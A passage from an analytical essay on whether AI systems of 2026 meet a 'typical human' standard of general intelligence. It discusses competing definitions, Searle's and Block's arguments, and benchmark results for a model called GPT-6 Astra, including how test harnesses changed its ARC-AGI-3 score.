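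Burnell and colleagues also treat tools differently from Hendrycks and colleagues, who disable external tools in the memory tests. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any built-in tools, and care about what it accomplishes rather than how. An AI product that keeps notes between sessions could therefore do well on memory by their method and score zero by the other. People use diaries too, so it isn't obvious which method is fairer, but a comparison with people who must rely on memory alone would favour the machine with notes.

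Burnell and colleagues published profiles of three hypothetical systems in March 2026. They judged existing benchmarks inadequate for profiling a real system, with large gaps in their coverage of attention, metacognition, learning and social cognition.

### Do human categories fit machines?

Both lists come from research on people, and abilities that go together in people may not do so in machines. A psychologist can estimate a child's general ability from an hour of testing because scores on different mental tests correlate. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that this works for AI. They give all ten components equal weight because reasoning tests, which are good predictors of how people do on other tests, may not be good predictors of how machines do.

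Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for a general factor in the benchmark scores of 39 language models released between 2019 and 2025. He used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. In people, one such combination typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in mental test scores. Among the 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks, the combination accounted for 90 per cent.

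Language models' abilities rise and fall together more than people's do, so in the psychologist's sense they appear to have more general intelligence. But much of this may be because early models did badly on everything and later ones did well on everything. Similarly, a study of children aged four to sixteen would find that those with bigger feet know more words, because they are older. Krakauer points out this problem himself, and adds that the models learned from overlapping text and that companies optimise them for known benchmarks.

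Krakauer therefore also analysed the models period by period, using four benchmarks. The general factor accounted for 92 per cent of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64 per cent from September 2024, when models trained to reason step by step appeared. AI abilities may be becoming less correlated as developers specialise their models, but the drop could also be noise, because the first figure rests on eight models and the second on four. He calls his results provisional.

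Even a score of 90 per cent on Krakauer's five benchmarks would reveal little about the domains in which GPT-5 did worst. The benchmarks cover general knowledge, two levels of mathematics, programming and graduate-level science, but none tests hearing or whether a model remembers what someone told it days earlier. High scores in mathematics don't guarantee that a model has a memory, so testers have to assess each domain directly.

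Another limitation of using factor analysis to identify domains is that it detects abilities through differences between people, so it misses any ability that everyone has to the same degree. For example, hardly anyone forgets halfway through a conversation whom they are talking to. A test of this would be useless for ranking people, so intelligence tests are unlikely to include it, but a machine might fail it.

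### Physical and social abilities

The typical-human standard covers only intellectual domains, which assumes that they can be separated from physical ones. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude movement and touch because they want to measure the mind and not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". But their list still includes some physical skills. One point for speed depends on how fast and accurately a system moves a mouse pointer, and the auditory tasks include humming along to a beat. Burnell and colleagues, by contrast, count movement among the things a mind generates.

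The separation may also reflect what people find difficult. Goldfeder and colleagues cite Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers do poorly at tasks people find easy, such as walking, and well at tasks people find hard, such as chess. Walking feels physical because it takes little conscious thought, but controlling legs on uneven ground takes a lot of computation. A standard that counts chess and leaves out walking might therefore exclude some of the most demanding things brains do.

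Testers can sometimes separate the thinking in a physical task from the movement. One sample question in the AGI Score shows an open suitcase with several coloured lines and asks which line the zip should follow, which a system can answer without hands. This works less well when each movement depends on how the last one felt, as when a plumber tightens an old joint and stops just before it cracks. The plumber's judgement is surely a kind of knowledge, but nobody can test it on paper.

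Leaving such skills out is defensible as long as nobody treats the result as a forecast about jobs. Hendrycks and colleagues say that they are measuring "human-level AI", as opposed to "economy-level AI", and that their score doesn't directly predict automation.

Social abilities are easier to include, but the two lists give them very different weight. Burnell and colleagues make social cognition one of their ten faculties. Hendrycks and colleagues spread it over several components, placing empathy under common sense and the recognition of facial expressions under vision. They give only two points out of 100 specifically to theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know or want. In a sample question, Mary takes a can of crisps to the till, and the test-taker must say whether she is likely to know that the crisps inside are mouldy. A system that failed every such question could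 still score 98 per cent, but the same weakness could put one of Burnell and colleagues' ten faculties below the human median.

Both approaches test social ability mainly in short episodes. Much of what people call social skill, such as winning back a customer's trust after a mistake, takes longer and depends on how the other person responds.

### Are people general?

Goldfeder and colleagues, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, reject the comparison with people. They argue that evolution specialised human intelligence for the tasks that mattered to survival, and that it seems general to people only because they can't see which abilities they lack. Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player in history. Ordinary computer programs beat him easily, so they argue that he is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it. On this view,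 the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues is inconsistent because it calls an AI "general" for matching human intelligence, which is specialised.

Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to do well in every possible environment. In their view, the brain is general in the way a computer is, because it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory. Under realistic limits, people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

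They are probably right about that, but it matters little for the typical-human standard, which concerns the range of things people do rather than all possible problems. Whether that range should be called "general" is a question about the label. The standard can be clear without covering everything, just as a driving licence is a clear qualification even though the test doesn't cover tanks.

The same reply applies to their mathematical argument. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no single learning method is best for every problem, to show that no AI can be good at literally everything. Human abilities cover a much narrower range of problems. If the earlier estimate is roughly right, about one adult in eleven reaches the median in each of ten broad mental abilities, so mathematics does not rule out a system that does the same.

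Goldfeder and colleagues answer the objection that they are quibbling over a word by arguing that the name of a field's ultimate goal affects what its researchers try to build, and that imitating people is too modest a goal. They would rather aim for AI that quickly learns to outperform people at anything important, including things people can't do at all. Someone can accept this argument about what to build and still want to know when machines reach the human range. Their argument does expose a limit of any list of human abilities, which gives no credit for skills that people lack. Two systems could have identical profiles on all ten faculties even if one could also navigate by echo, like a bat.

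## Is matching human performance enough?

Even a system that matched people in every domain on an agreed list might not be as intelligent as they are. Suppose two pupils each get 17 out of 20 in a French test. If one grew up speaking French and the other started learning it that week, their teacher will probably think the beginner has more talent for languages. If a third pupil got 17 by copying, the teacher won't credit him with knowing any French.

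People who disagree about whether equal results show equal intelligence usually hold one of three views about what intelligence is:

| View | What intelligence is | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Doing intellectual tasks well | Results on a wide enough range of tasks |
| Learning | Acquiring new skills efficiently | Results on unfamiliar tasks, plus a record of what the system already knew and how much practice it had |
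| Process | Producing the results in the right way | Facts about how the system works inside, because results alone are never enough |

The typical-human standard is a version of the performance view. Müller and Bostrom defined their level by behaviour for practical reasons, but those reasons don't show that performance is all there is to intelligence.

### Skill and the ability to acquire it

François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI puzzles, gave the best-known version of the learning view in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over some range of tasks, given its priors, its experience and the generalisation difficulty of the tasks. Priors are the relevant knowledge or structure the system starts with, such as opening moves that a programmer puts into a chess program. Experience is the practice it gets. Generalisation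 difficulty is how much the situations it must handle differ from the ones it practised on. A child who has practised dividing by whole numbers has to generalise only a little to do another such sum, and more to divide by a decimal.

In simplified form, a system's score on one task is

(skill × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience)

and its intelligence is the average over all the tasks in the range. Chollet's full version uses algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in something by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Suppose two programs each start with 10 units of relevant priors and reach the same skill at an equally difficult task, one after 10 units of experience and the other after 990. The quick learner used 20 units in total and the slow one 1,000, so the quick learner scores fifty times as high.

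Without the division, developers could get a high score by adding priors or experience. Chollet points out that unlimited amounts of either can make a system skilled at any number of tasks while leaving it hardly able to generalise. Krakauer raises this point against *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, which credited GPT-4 with a form of general intelligence because it solved new problems in mathematics, coding, medicine and law. The strength of the objection depends on how new those problems were. If they were nothing like the training data, solving them should count in the model's favour on Chollet's own definition.

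The 2024 dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but questions whether his definition covers everything people ordinarily mean by the word. An elderly judge who is slow to learn new software may still decide hard cases brilliantly, and most people would call her intelligent.

The other difficulty is working out what people's priors are. Children learn to speak from far less language than a language model needs, but if evolution stored a good deal of grammar in their DNA, they had a head start that should be counted in Chollet's formula. *AI Learning Efficiency*, an essay on a Wellesley College website, argues that people more likely inherit an ability to learn than information about language. If so, children really are much more efficient learners than language models, though nobody has an exact figure for their priors.

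### Two systems with equal scores

Suppose an insurer tests two systems on 500 household claims, and each handles 450 correctly, as many as a typical claims handler. The insurer then starts selling pet insurance. System A reads the new policy, works alongside an experienced colleague and by the end of the week handles pet claims as well as a typical new employee would. System B keeps misclassifying pet claims, for example by recording a dog's operation as storm damage. Its developers collect several thousand pet claims and spend eight weeks retraining it, and the new version does as well as System A.

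On the performance view, A and B were equal before the change, unequal for a couple of months and then equal again. On the learning view, A was probably more intelligent all along, but the test on household claims couldn't show it. A might, however, have already trained on another company's pet claims, in which case much of its impressive performance that week came from prior knowledge. On the process view, nobody has yet shown that either system is intelligent.

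Learning also matters to an employer who cares only about results. If the insurer launches a new product every 13 weeks, A is competent for 12 of those weeks and B for five. They would score the same on a test given on a single day, but over a year A does the job 92 per cent of the time and B 38 per cent.

Whether B also learned, only more slowly, depends on what "B" refers to. A commenter on *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, asks why anyone should draw the line between GPT-4 and GPT-5, or between two conversations with the same model. The commenter thinks that without a natural way to pick out one system, one cannot even claim that it is intelligent. That goes too far, since testers can specify a version of the model and the tools that come with it, but their choice can decide the result. If the retrained version is a new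 system, B never learned about pets, and its developers built a successor that already knew about them, but if the developers count as part of the system, B can learn with a great deal of human help.

An intermediate case is a system that learns quickly from material in its context window but doesn't retain what it learns. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* reports a common claim that language models need many examples to learn a concept in training but only a few in the context window. Such a system might handle pet claims well on Tuesday with the policy in its context window, and need to start again on Wednesday. The same essay asks whether learning to drive in a few dozen hours, solving an ARC-AGI puzzle and settling into a new job all draw on one skill. If they don't, success at the puzzles is weak evidence that a system could learn to handle pet claims.

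Whether B meets the typical-human standard depends on the list of domains. Burnell and colleagues include learning among their ten faculties, and Morris and colleagues include it among the tasks for their Competent level, so B would fail that part of either test. B could pass if the list contained only existing jobs. But learning surely belongs on the list, since people ordinarily learn new jobs. Testers can measure it by comparing how well the system and a typical person do a new job after a week in it. This doesn't require Chollet's formula or an estimate of anyone's priors.

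### The Chinese room and the lookup table

The process view is harder to accommodate, because the best-known arguments for it start by supposing that the machine's performance is perfect.

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) argues against "strong AI", the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands things. Its example is a program that answers questions about stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. When asked whether the man ate it, the program should answer no, although the story doesn't say so.

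Searle imagines carrying out the program himself in Chinese, a language he can't read. He sits in a locked room with a story and some questions in Chinese, and uses an English rulebook to choose which symbols to hand back, recognising them only by their shapes. With good enough rules, his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he has no idea that the story is about a hamburger. A computer running the same program does nothing that he doesn't do, so he concludes that it understands nothing either.

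The usual reply is that Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook and the paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The system would then be part of him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese, so he argues that the system wouldn't either. This step is doubtful, since a part can have a property that the whole lacks (a bicycle's wheels are round but the bicycle isn't). Still, Searle is right that good answers alone don't prove that the system understands, because whether good answers are enough for understanding is the point in dispute.

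Searle's argument does not count against a machine under the typical-human standard. He stipulates that the Chinese room's answers are as good as a native speaker's, so the room passes in this domain. No test result would persuade him that a machine understands, because he thinks understanding depends on having the same causal powers as a brain.

Block is more generous to machines in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He argues that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing behind it, but he doesn't think the processing has to be human. If Martians traded with us, wrote for our journals and made films we enjoyed, it would be "crude human chauvinism" to call them unintelligent because their minds worked differently.

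Block does think some kinds of processing are too simple to count as intelligent. One real example is Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist. It looked for key words, so any sentence containing "father" might get the reply "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" The program was about two hundred lines of code, yet Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

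That program fooled people only briefly, so Block imagines one that could keep fooling them for an hour. Its programmers list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which the machine's side makes sense. When a judge types something, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with the exchange so far and types the next line. It would reply sensibly to anything the judge typed, but only by looking up answers that its programmers had worked out.

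Nobody could build this machine. If the judge makes 50 remarks in the hour and chooses each from only 1,000 options, the list has to cover 1,000⁵⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰, sequences of remarks, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. This doesn't affect Block's argument, which is about whether sensible behaviour guarantees intelligence in principle, but it limits what we can conclude from the example about real machines. A computer that fits in a building and replies sensibly to almost anything can't be relying on a complete list, so it must be using a method that needs less storage.

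The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, draws the opposite lesson from the lookup table. He argues that the table shows an unintelligent system could produce the right behaviour, that how large such a system must be is then an open question, and that language models show it can be much smaller than the universe. The last step assumes that language models are unintelligent, which his opponents deny.

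A test of learning wouldn't expose the lookup table either. A judge could spend the hour teaching it a new card game, and the list would contain the replies of a beginner who gradually improves. Chollet's formula would give the table a tiny score because the whole list counts as priors. But to apply the formula, testers have to know how the programmers built the machine, so judging it by its learning also requires more than observing results.

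### The argument of Chen and colleagues

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in Nature, argue that current language models have general intelligence. The argument has six steps:

1. People have general intelligence. Some philosophers think that nobody does, but Chen and colleagues set that view aside.
2. General intelligence means enough breadth (ability in many domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and enough depth (strong performance within them). It has no exact threshold. Clear cases show roughly what "enough" means: a person qualifies and a pocket calculator doesn't.
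3. It doesn't require perfection or mastery of every subject, because no person has either. A system also doesn't have to work the way a human brain does, or to be superintelligent.
4. People judge one another's intelligence from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head. The same kind of inference is fair for machines.
5. Language models provide this kind of evidence, and more of it than people normally ask of each other.
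6. So language models have general intelligence.

Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers, according to Johnson, writing for the University of California. The lowest tier, the Turing-test level, requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a 2025 study at the university's San Diego campus, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time, much more often than they took the real people to be human. The expert tier requires gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues think that the leading models have reached the first two tiers, and that the third can't be required because hardly any human reaches it.

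Chen and colleagues also answer several objections, including that language models lack agency, meaning they don't set their own goals and usually act only when a user gives them a task. They accept this description but compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which they say would still count as intelligent because it answered accurately, even though it spoke only when consulted. The philosopher Will Conner, also writing at Daily Nous, finds this reply too brief because general intelligence plausibly includes forming new goals in new situations.

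The oracle comparison is better than Conner allows. Someone could ask an accurate oracle every minute what to do next and follow its advice, which would supply most of the missing initiative. But the objection still matters for the typical-human standard, because a system can be good at answering questions and bad at noticing what needs to be done. A school caretaker who fixes only what people report to him is worse at the job than one who also spots a loose handrail himself.

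On embodiment, Chen and colleagues point out that people would call an alien intelligent if it communicated only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence. Daniel Story, another commenter at Daily Nous, notices a tension between their informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do, and their claim that it is anthropocentric to expect abilities that involve a body. The typical-human standard mostly avoids this problem because it covers only intellectual domains and is openly a comparison with people. Conner makes a more serious version of the objection, suggesting that bodies matter because they let an agent act, get feedback from its surroundings and adjust. If so, a system without a body should perform poorly on tasks that need such adjustment, and testers can look for that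 directly.

Their reply on learning is the weakest. They answer the objection that children need far fewer examples than language models do by saying that a chess master who took ten years to get there is just as good as one who took a year. That is true of chess, but if both players took up Go tomorrow, most people would bet on the one who had needed only a year. Slow learning doesn't make an existing skill any worse, but the ability to learn could still be part of general intelligence, and it was the only difference between A and B for the insurer with the new pet policy.

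### Are people and language models comparable?

The fourth step, from behaviour to intelligence, is an old idea and has attracted the most criticism. Harnad (1991) wrote in *Other Bodies, Other Minds* that in practice everyone uses some form of Turing's test to decide whether others have minds. But he meant a test of everything a body with a mind can do, which is much more than exchanging text.

Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, objects that only the human mind is a black box. Nobody fully understands how people produce intelligent behaviour, and there is no rival to intelligence as an explanation for it. Engineers built language models, though, and know that they work by predicting the next piece of text. Vannacci thinks this explains the models' behaviour without appealing to intelligence. To establish AGI, researchers would need evidence that the known mechanism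 can't fully account for what the system does.

No machine could pass that test, because some mechanism accounts for everything a machine does. People might one day fail it too. If neuroscientists explained every human action in terms of nerve cells, nobody would conclude that Einstein had been unintelligent. Vannacci also overstates how much engineers know. Developers train a model to predict text, but that doesn't explain how the finished model arrives at a particular answer. Bergen, who co-wrote the Nature commentary, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful".

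Maudlin has a better version of the objection. When people infer intelligence from someone's behaviour, they also rely on knowing that the person has a normal human brain and isn't reading the answers off a phone. He compares this to judging whether a piece of fruit grew on a plant. In a grocery shop a glance is enough, but it wouldn't be if you knew that many people had spent years making convincing imitations.

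This objection affects the typical-human standard, even though Maudlin's concern is what intelligence is. Like Davis's warning about tests designed for people, it is a reason to test each of a machine's abilities separately instead of inferring some from others. That requires more testing, but it doesn't prevent a machine from meeting the standard.

*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, describes a comparison in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. Their final ratings often agreed. But where the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident verdicts. Quattrociocchi and colleagues take this as a sign that similar outputs can come from very different processes. Such a difference can also affect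 performance, since knowing when one might be wrong is part of judging well, and a test that scored confidence as well as accuracy would have revealed it here.

Another criticism is that the argument assumes what it should prove. Anyone who accepts the fourth step already agrees that behaviour is good evidence of intelligence in a machine, which Searle denies. Salvaggio (2026) similarly argues in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* that it is circular to treat a language model's text as evidence of thought, because developers optimise these models to produce text that looks like the work of a thinking person. He would say that a model that passes the bar exam behaves as if it knows the law.

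Salvaggio's complaint is strongest for tests that measure only how something looks, such as a short conversation, and much weaker for tests where the result has to work. He accepts this for computer code. Because code either runs or doesn't, it is hard to tell a machine that behaves as if it can code from one that can. The typical-human standard needs only evidence that the results work, although this can be hard to get in domains such as comforting someone, where people disagree about what counts as success.

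One commenter at Leiter Reports thinks the comparison is unfair to people because language models have access to far more data, memory and energy. The commenter suggests comparing a machine with a human who uses the same energy and space, and likens current comparisons to firing a projectile from a cannon, noting that it follows a bird's path, and announcing that "we achieved flight". Comparing energy use makes sense when measuring a machine's efficiency. But an airliner flies even though it burns more fuel than a goose, and most of the consequences people expect from human-level AI depend on whether it can do the work at a price somebody will pay.

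### General intelligence and the typical person

The remaining objections are about the term "AGI". The blog post *Turing cycles* says Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI", which many people use interchangeably with superintelligence and which brings to mind science-fiction robots. Someone who reads that AGI has arrived may therefore believe much more than the argument supports. Quattrociocchi and colleagues object that the commentary redefines AGI, which they say originally meant robust and flexible competence across many environments. But early definitions varied, and Gubrud's was partly about industrial and military usefulness.

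*Turing cycles* describes human-level intelligence as a "complicated grab bag of abilities", so the answer to the question in the commentary's title may be yes in one sense and no in another. This is a problem for the typical-human standard, which covers nearly all of those abilities, but not for Chen and colleagues, who require only enough breadth and depth.

A system can therefore meet one standard and fail the other. David Duffy, in the discussion at Daily Nous, compares language models that can't recall earlier conversations to people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, and doesn't think such a deficit rules out general intelligence. He is probably right. A retired engineer with the syndrome might still explain how a bridge carries its load, win at chess and follow a joke, even though he can't match a typical person at remembering what happened this morning. If Chen and colleagues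 are right about language models, a model could be generally intelligent, as the engineer is, and still fall short of the typical-human standard.

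## Do the systems of 2026 meet the standard?

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, presented the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September 2026. He told reporters that people would probably look back on this period as the time when AGI was created, adding "I think it might be about this model" (Live Science, *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*). On 6 September, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". According to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), he credited Astra and promised 400,000 more GPUs, the chips that Nvidia sells to run such models.

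Neither man named a definition or a test, as the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out. In March, Huang had described AGI as the ability to create a company worth $1 billion, but Fortune (2026) notes that his post didn't mention this definition. It would be an odd test of human-level ability, since hardly any human has created such a company. OpenAI was more cautious than its president and made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

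### Tests that Astra has and hasn't taken

The AGI Society compared Astra with tests that researchers have proposed since Turing. Astra itself has results on some of them, including ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, and FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The society relied on evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and for the Lovelace test, which a machine passes by creating something that its designers can't explain. Astra has no direct results for other items on the society's list, such as the coffee test and work with robots. The results that OpenAI published at the launch all come from tasks on a computer.

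It is reasonable to rely on results from earlier models for conversation, since a newer model is unlikely to be worse at it. Doing so is riskier for the Lovelace test, which depends on whether the designers of the system being tested can explain what it made.

Within days of the two announcements, OpenAI also disclosed a proposed solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra helped to formalise and check it. The AGI Society warns that abilities spread across several systems don't all belong to Astra. The same caution applies to the typical-human standard, which a single system must meet.

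The society also included a test by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the industry, and Miles Brundage, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024. They listed ten tasks and proposed that completing eight would be strong evidence of generality. Many educated adults could do four of them: follow a new film, follow a new novel, write a short biography without making things up, and learn an unfamiliar video game. Three others require Pulitzer-caliber books, Oscar-caliber screenplays and Nobel-caliber discoveries. A system that did everything except those three would complete only seven tasks, so passing requires at least one kind of work that almost nobody can do.

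Marcus replied to Huang that only one or two of the ten tasks had been met, according to 0dev's brief summary, *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release*. A typical human would fail this test too, so failing it doesn't put Astra below that level. But if Marcus's count is right, Astra also fails at least two of the four easier tasks, which would count against it under the typical-human standard. One of those four, learning an unfamiliar game, is close to what ARC-AGI-3 measures.

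### Learning a game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to experiment to find out what the keys do and what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each level, the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) divides the human baseline, h, by the number of actions the AI took, a, and squares the result:

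level score = (h / a)²

If the human baseline is 10 actions and the AI takes 20, it scores 25 per cent. If it takes 100, it scores 1 per cent. An unfinished level scores zero, and a cap limits the extra credit for beating people. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5, so a player who matches the baseline on the first four levels but never finishes the fifth scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/15, or 67 per cent. The final score is the average over the games.

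In March 2026, the best model scored 0.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent in July. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for Astra, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent. The scores differ because ARC Prize ran the model in two different harnesses, the software through which a model receives information and acts.

Astra's score of 62.7 per cent depends on both the levels it finished and the number of actions it took, so it isn't the share of games finished. A model could get that score by finishing every level with about 26 per cent more actions than the baseline, or by matching the baseline on some levels and failing the others. The second is probably closer to what happened, since ARC Prize observes that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do.

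### What "humans can solve 100%" means

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games. As with ARC-AGI-2, this is a collective score. About ten people tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of those people finished every level.

Individual people did much worse. ARC Prize lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, and 145 of them (42 per cent) reached the end. All ten people who tried the easiest game finished it, but only two of twelve finished one of the hardest. Only six of the games had a completion rate above 50 per cent. The private games, which ARC Prize uses to score AI models, are harder for both people and machines.

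Impatience probably explains less of this than it did for ARC-AGI-2. People again earned a bonus for each success, but this time ARC Prize excluded the sessions of participants who rushed through hard games looking for easier ones. *Game2Player* (2026) reports a similar success rate for a different set of games. Its fifteen human players succeeded at 51.8 per cent of the tasks in games they hadn't seen before, although they had to play in real time, while AI models could pause the game at every step.

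OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the gameplay logs that the average tester would score 48 per cent on the public games. OpenAI benefits from a low human score, but this estimate is believable because so many people failed to finish.

The official human baseline is harder to beat than the average tester because it excludes everyone who got stuck. For each level, it is the median number of actions among the people who finished that level. Astra, in the harness that gave it 99.9 per cent, used fewer actions than this baseline on 96 per cent of levels, so headlines about beating the "median human" understate the result. In the game that only two of twelve people finished, the baseline for the last level comes from those two, and a system that beats it has outperformed at least eleven of the twelve on that level.

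The verdict on Astra depends on both the comparison group and the harness:

| Comparison group | Standard harness (62.7%) | Provider's adapter (99.9%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average tester (about 48%, on easier games) | Astra is better | Astra is much better |
| Median player among those who finished each level (100%) | Astra is worse | Astra is at least as good |
| All the testers together, counting only whether anyone finished | Astra is probably worse | About equal |

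Efficiency no longer separates people from machines on the games, although ARC Prize had expected it to do so even after machines could finish them.

### Should the model keep its thoughts between moves?

The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. It doesn't preserve the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, so the model has to rely on notes it has saved. The provider's adapter preserves the reasoning and condenses older material when the record gets too long.

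A chess player who forgot her plans after every move and had only a notepad to remind her would probably lose to people she could normally beat. The human testers kept their thoughts between moves, so the adapter makes for a fairer comparison with people. The standard harness is more useful for comparing companies' models with one another. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the like-for-like comparison with OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, is 62.7 per cent against 7.8, not the widely repeated 99.9 against 7.8.

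Keeping Astra's reasoning mattered more than how much it reasoned. In the adapter, Astra scored 96.7 per cent even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points above its best score in the standard harness. OpenAI had found that the same kind of change raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

People can also build help for a model into a harness. Researchers at Duke University built a harness after studying a few of the public games. It raised the score of an Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another. Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, therefore rules out harnesses that people design for the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He accepts general settings that every customer can use, and the adapter's settings seem to qualify.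 Astra also scored above 96 per cent with the adapter at every level of reasoning effort, so the adapter's benefit doesn't seem limited to a few games.

People still cost less than Astra. Astra's run that scored 99.9 per cent cost about $18,800 for 55 games, or $342 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempted game before bonuses, so Astra cost roughly 27 times as much. An employer would care about that difference, although prices for this kind of work may fall.

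Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, had scored 100 per cent with an adapter by December 2026. We can learn little more about such models from the games, because their scores cannot go any higher.

ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. It points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age that the games measure only "a very specific part of AGI". They seem to measure that part well. Astra can work out an unfamiliar game as efficiently as people who succeed at it, which is strong evidence against the claim that it only repeats what it saw in training. But each game takes a person a few minutes, so the result doesn't show whether Astra could still use what it learned a month later.

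### Strong and weak results

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives these scores from September 2026:

| Test | What it covers | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 97.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96.0% |
| SRE-Bench | Working out how a program works without its source code | 88.0% |
| DeepSWE | Software engineering | 74.1% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% |
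| Agents' Last Exam | Realistic office tasks | 59.3% |
| AutomationBench | Office workflows with several steps | 41.4% |

The percentages aren't on a common scale, so they don't establish a jagged profile, with abilities far above human level in some domains and below it in others. A typical adult would solve practically none of the FrontierMath problems, so Astra is far above human level there. But Astra may not be below human level on AutomationBench, because OpenAI gives no human score and a typical office worker might also fail most of the tasks.

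ARC-AGI-2 allows a more direct comparison because people took it too. Astra scored 95 per cent, while the published averages for people range from about 53 to 75 per cent, depending on who calculated them and how.

The lower scores are also rising quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 18.1 per cent on AutomationBench, less than half Astra's score. On OSWorld 2.0, Astra scored about 7 points higher than its predecessor and took 40 minutes per task instead of 75.

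Some of the remaining weaknesses are hard to see in a table like this. In an April 2026 interview, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind listed several things AI still lacked. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* summarises them as continual learning, memory, reasoning and consistency. His list predates Astra, but most of it still seems to apply.

Continual learning means using new experience to get better at later tasks. A new waiter learns which regulars want their coffee first, and after a few weeks he can carry three plates without thinking. Today's models don't automatically update what they know in this way.

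Memory is improving, partly through better use of notes. In Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, Astra can keep notes during a long job and search its earlier work for details it didn't write down. Notes work well for facts, such as why last Tuesday's repair failed, but less well as a substitute for practice, such as the practice needed to learn the violin. How much notes can help these systems may depend on how much of ordinary work relies on facts rather than practice, which is an open question.

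Hassabis's complaint about reasoning was that models solve difficult mathematical problems and then make elementary mistakes. This is partly a problem of consistency, which also shows up in Astra's results. On SRE-Bench, Astra solved 88.0 per cent of the tasks on the first attempt and 99.2 per cent within four, so it could do nearly all of them, but not every time. If a job had ten essential steps and Astra had an independent 88 per cent chance of getting each one right, it would finish the job correctly only 28 per cent of the time (0.88¹⁰ ≈ 0.28). The odds are somewhat better in real jobs, because workers can fix mistakes, but only the ones they notice.

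Goertzel told Musser that Astra does nothing he couldn't do himself, though it works faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. This may be a fair comparison with Goertzel, but it doesn't show that Astra is below a typical adult, who also couldn't do much of what Goertzel does.

### Three readings of the standard

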